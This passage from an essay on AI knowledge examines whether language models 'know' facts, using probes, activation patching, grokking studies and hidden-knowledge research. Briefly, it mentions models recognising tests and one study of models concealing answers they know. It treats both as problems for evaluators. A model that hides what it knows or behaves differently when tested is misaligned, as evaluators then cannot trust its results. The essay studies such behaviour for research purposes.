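Boyle uses bears to show how scientists can agree about an animal but classify it differently because their purposes differ. The bears on some Alaskan islands descend from both polar bears and brown bears, and can breed with either. A geneticist counts them as polar bears, but an ecologist does not, because they are brown and live as brown bears do.

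The word "knowledge" may work in the same way. A pharmacist deciding whether to rely on a model's answers about dosages needs a category based on reliability, and a well-tested model might belong in it. The same model might not fit the category needed by a psychologist, who wants to explain how perception, memory and action produce beliefs. If the two argue about whether the model "knows" the dosage, each may be right for their own purpose. Boyle does not think all such disputes are merely about words, because which categories give the best predictions and explanations in each field is a question of fact. But her view that natural kinds are relative to a field is controversial, and someone who thinks there is one true kind of knowledge will still want to know whether the pharmacist or the psychologist has found it.

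The lack of an evolutionary history is the biggest obstacle to extending Kornblith's argument to models. If knowledge were a kind based on descent, models could not have it. Even on his own view, researchers cannot appeal to natural selection in the case of models, so they have to show that training produced a capacity that stays reliable in the conditions they care about. Uncertainty about which system knows, and in what environment, defeats only claims that do not specify the system and the environment.

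Human training text, revision and test recognition make a model's behaviour weaker evidence of what it knows, but none of them implies that it lacks knowledge. Evaluators can make up for much of the weakness from the first two by using new questions and stored weights. Test recognition is harder to deal with, especially when evaluators want to use a model's failures to show what it cannot do.

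## What evidence from inside the model adds

Asking more questions may not help when a model might have detected that it is being tested, or might be using a shortcut nobody has thought of. Researchers who have the model's weights can study its activations, the numbers the network computes between prompt and answer. They can train a classifier to extract information from the activations, or change the activations and see whether the answer changes.

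### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) describes how researchers use probes to look for a representation of truth. They give a language model sentences such as "China is bigger than the Vatican" and "Russia is smaller than Hungary", record the activations at one layer, and label those activations "true" or "false". They then train the probe on the labelled activations, without the sentences. If it then correctly labels activations from new sentences, the activations contain information that separates those true sentences from the false ones.

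A model's activations may carry traces of the text that have no effect on its answer. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, imagine a similar case in which someone throws block letters that spell a word into a pond. Someone with good enough equipment could work out the word from the ripples, but this would not show that the pond represents the word.

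To find out whether the model uses some information, researchers have to intervene. The simplest intervention is ablation, which means disabling part of the network and seeing what the model can no longer do. The results can be hard to interpret, because one neuron often helps encode several unrelated things. Activation patching is more precise. A researcher runs the model on "The capital of France is" and saves the activations, then runs it on "The capital of Germany is" with one component's activations replaced by the saved ones. If the answer changes from "Berlin" to "Paris", that component carries information that helps determine the answer. If nothing changes, the component may be irrelevant, or another component may carry the same information.

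Researchers can also combine the two methods. Millière and Buckner describe work by Ravfogel and colleagues, who used probes to find where BERT encodes whether a word is inside a relative clause. They then altered the activations to encode the wrong answer and checked whether BERT made the agreement errors that linguistic theory predicts.

### Modular addition

The best-known case in which internal evidence revealed more than test scores comes from *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained small transformers to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 = 7. They trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. Their main network soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the others. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to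 nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues worked out the finished network's method from its weights and activations. It treats each number as a rotation, combines the two rotations, and gives every possible answer *c* a score based on

cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113),

where *k* is a whole number called the frequency. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only for the right answer, but with any single frequency the best wrong answers score 0.998. The network adds up the scores for five frequencies. Each frequency has different runners-up, so the right answer stands out in the total. When the researchers removed the five frequencies, accuracy fell to chance. When they removed the other 95% of frequencies, the network did slightly better.

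They then applied the same analysis to earlier stages of training, removing everything except the five frequencies. With this restriction, the network's errors started to fall well before its ordinary test results improved, so the network was already building the general method while its test score was still low. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the memorised answers as "noise" that hampered this method. Training included weight decay, a steady pressure towards smaller weights, which eventually removed the memorised answers. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) cites Varma and colleagues' explanation that weight decay favours the general method because that method produces larger scores for weights of a given size.

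Nanda and colleagues identified the five frequencies by studying the network after training, so someone examining it halfway through would not have known which frequencies to keep.

Newer work supports the basic method but makes it less clear when the network acquired it. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a simpler two-layer network on a clock with 23 hours. Each neuron ended up with one frequency, and the network added the neurons' outputs to score each possible answer. This also raises the scores of two wrong answers, twice the first number and twice the second. For 3 + 5, these are 6 and 10, but each gets only half the boost that 8 gets, so 8 has the highest score and the network still chooses it.

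While this network was memorising, its neurons already contained a messy version of the final pattern, with many frequencies growing at once. It got the training pairs and their mirror images right, such as 5 + 3 when it had trained on 3 + 5, but it failed on pairs it had seen in neither order. Weight decay then removed all but the strongest frequency in each neuron. On this account, the network had most of the ingredients of the general method while it was memorising, and the memorised answers were not a separate thing masking that method. Whether it already had the ability depends on whether the later pruning counts as removing interference or as finishing the learning.

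### Facts a model encodes but does not state

Modular addition is a toy problem, but Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested whether language models encode more facts than they state. They used three models with 7 to 9 billion weights (Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2) and roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from each model and added the correct answer if the model had not produced it. Another language model marked the answers.

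They measure knowledge by pairing each right answer with each wrong one and counting the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher. For example, they asked Gemma which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. Two right answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones made eight pairs. Scoring each answer by Gemma's probability of producing it got three pairs right. Scoring by its probability of replying "True" when asked whether the answer was correct got five right, and scoring with a probe on its activations got all eight right.

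Across all the questions, the probe's score was on average 40% higher than the best score from the models' output probabilities. The gap was 57% for Gemma but 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not given a correct answer in 1,000 attempts. After 1,000 independent failures, a tester can put a 95% confidence upper bound of about 0.3% on the model's success rate under those conditions. Even if that bound is correct, she could be wrong to conclude that the fact is missing from the network.

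Gekhman and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. The comparison is imperfect because a person in that state recognises the word when she hears it, whereas here a separate classifier does the recognising. Having the model itself judge a proposed answer is a closer match, but Gemma gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same 98% probability of being correct. If knowing a fact requires being able to use it, the classifier's success does not show that Gemma knew who made the bus.

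It is also unclear how much of this hidden information requires access to the inside of the model. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, some premises and asked whether a conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions did. The model answered "YES" every time, so its answers did not distinguish valid conclusions from invalid ones. A probe on the model's activations, tested on logical structures that were not in the probe's training data, gave a valid conclusion a higher score than an invalid one 96% of the time.

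But the model's output scores already contained most of this information. The score for "YES" minus the score for "NO" was higher for a valid conclusion than for an invalid one 89% of the time. This difference was above zero for all 1,200 conclusions, so the model never answered "NO". When the researchers raised the threshold for "YES" from zero to about 2.9, accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Putting four solved examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. In a model with 8 billion weights, the probe ranked conclusions only 0.8 percentage points better than the output scores did.

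Some of the probe's success also came from how plausible the conclusions sounded. A probe without access to the premises still ranked the conclusions correctly 82% of the time. When the false conclusions used the same words as the true ones with the roles swapped, its accuracy fell to 59%, while the probe with the premises reached 92%. The model had therefore done some logical inference that its answers did not show.

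These results do not refute Gekhman and colleagues, who also compared their probe with output probabilities and still found a gap. Choosing between "YES" and "NO" is a different task from recalling the name of a record label. But a tester should try the output scores before concluding that a fact can be detected only from inside the model. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) describes a more inventive behavioural test, which supplies the first token of the right answer and checks whether the model can complete it. As a control, the test also supplies first tokens of wrong answers of the same type to which the model assigns about equal probability.

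Internal evidence is most useful when a model might be withholding an answer, because failing a test then doesn't prove that it lacks the knowledge. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, reports that internal signs of recognition stayed strong when models concealed answers they knew, but weakened when further training had removed the knowledge.

### Whether internal findings need behaviour

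*A Bayesian epistemology for LLM evaluation* claims that internal evidence can settle questions that behavioural evidence cannot. Suppose one network does modular addition using rotations and another has memorised all 12,769 sums. Both answer every possible question correctly, so no question could tell them apart. But removing five frequencies would ruin the first network's accuracy and might barely affect the second's.

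Friedman and Duede think that internal methods are too fragile to show that a model has beliefs or other mental states, and that research should start with behaviour in varied situations. They cite a probe for truth that Azaria and Mitchell trained on sentences without negation. Levinstein and Herrmann found that it failed on sentences with "not", so it had not detected a general representation of truth. Friedman and Duede accept that later probes largely overcame this problem. They also worry that a probe may track something that usually correlates with truth, such as what experts widely believe.

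Their main argument concerns the difference between believing something and accepting it. A barrister may accept for the purposes of a trial that her client is innocent without believing it. Her acceptance guides what she says in court, but it depends on what is at stake, whereas a belief should stay the same across contexts and respond to evidence. A probe that detects "treats the client as innocent" in court would not show whether she believes it or only accepts it. To find out, we would have to see what she does in other situations, such as when she decides whether to lend him money.

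This is a good argument for testing models in varied situations, but not for relying only on outputs. Researchers could record activations while varying the stakes and the evidence. If a state that tracks "the client is innocent" disappeared whenever the trial was over, that would be evidence of acceptance, and researchers might see it before the answers differed.

Friedman and Duede also draw on a 2017 paper by the neuroscientist John Krakauer and colleagues, which discusses weakly electric fish. These fish use electric fields to find objects in the dark. Researchers had studied how the fish respond to signals that cover the whole body, but by watching them hunt, they learned that prey produce signals that cover only part of it. When the researchers tested these smaller signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed. Observing behaviour helped them choose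 which signals to test, but they still had to study the nervous system.

Friedman and Duede do not want to abandon work on the inside of models, but they think it is only part of what is needed, and not the largest part. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also discuss using behavioural and internal evidence together, and warn researchers to be careful about what they infer from the presence of information in a network. The remaining disagreement is mostly about which kind of evidence to prioritise, and that probably depends on the question. Behaviour is the natural evidence for whether a model gives safe advice, while internal evidence is more useful for finding out how it reached that advice.

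### The charge of circularity

A sceptic could say that internal evidence is only behavioural evidence relabelled. Suppose researchers label a state "knows that Paris is the capital of France" because it makes the model output "Paris". They cannot then explain the output by saying that the model knows the capital, because they chose the label on the basis of that output.

Researchers justify such labels partly by behaviour. Millière and Buckner report that, on mainstream philosophical theories, a state represents something only if it carries information about that thing, influences behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and can misrepresent that thing. Even Gekhman and colleagues, who were looking for facts that models do not state, trained their probes mostly on questions that the models had answered correctly.

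A label based on one behaviour can still predict others. Geneticists found the mutation that causes Huntington's disease by studying families with the disease, and doctors can now detect it in people who have no symptoms yet. Researchers who labelled an internal state by its effect on the answer "Paris" could test whether patching that state also changes the model's answers about the country's language and currency. This test also relies on behaviour, but the label doesn't guarantee its result. If patching changes only the word "Paris", the label was too broad.

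Villuri and colleagues face a version of this charge. Across 90 combinations of models and prompts, accuracy fell as the model's output scores moved further to one side of the threshold. This may seem true by definition, since the threshold determines the answer. But the explanation is not circular, because it could have been wrong. They reply that accuracy could instead have fallen because the models became worse at ranking valid conclusions above invalid ones, and they found that how well the models ranked them varied two to eight times less than accuracy did.

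### When a probe finds nothing

Gekhman and colleagues point out that one successful way of reading the activations is enough to show that hidden knowledge exists. To show that it doesn't exist, they would have to rule out every way of reading the activations. The asymmetry between "can" and "cannot" in behavioural tests therefore applies to probes too.

A probe may fail because it is applied to the wrong part of the model. In Qwen3-0.6B, probes on the first few layers did little better than chance at telling valid conclusions from invalid ones, while probes on layer 16 and above succeeded about 95% of the time. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) gives a more surprising example from very small networks trained on modular addition. The strength of the frequencies in the networks' embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for each input, had almost no relation to whether the networks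 succeeded on new sums. A regular pattern in their output scores predicted success much better. This is surprising because the 2023 work would lead one to expect clear frequencies in the embeddings of a network that had learned the general method.

The researcher may also be probing for the wrong concepts. A model trained on moves in the board game Othello keeps track of the board, but Friedman and Duede note that probes give very different results depending on whether researchers label the squares "black" and "white" or by whether they belong to the player whose turn it is. A simple probe can also miss information that the model encodes in a complicated way. A more powerful probe might find it, but might also compute the answer itself. For example, a probe that could do modular addition would give the right sum from activations that contained only the two original numbers.

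Finally, the information may not be in the model's activations yet. Villuri and colleagues also described an ant's moves on a grid and asked Qwen3-0.6B whether the ant ended up at a given point. With four to six moves, the probe scored 0.58, close to the 0.50 expected from guessing. This is reasonable evidence that the model had not worked out the ant's position, because the same kind of probe scored 0.70 with two or three moves. But the model had to answer at once. If it had written down the ant's position after each move, it might have had the right answer in its activations by the end.
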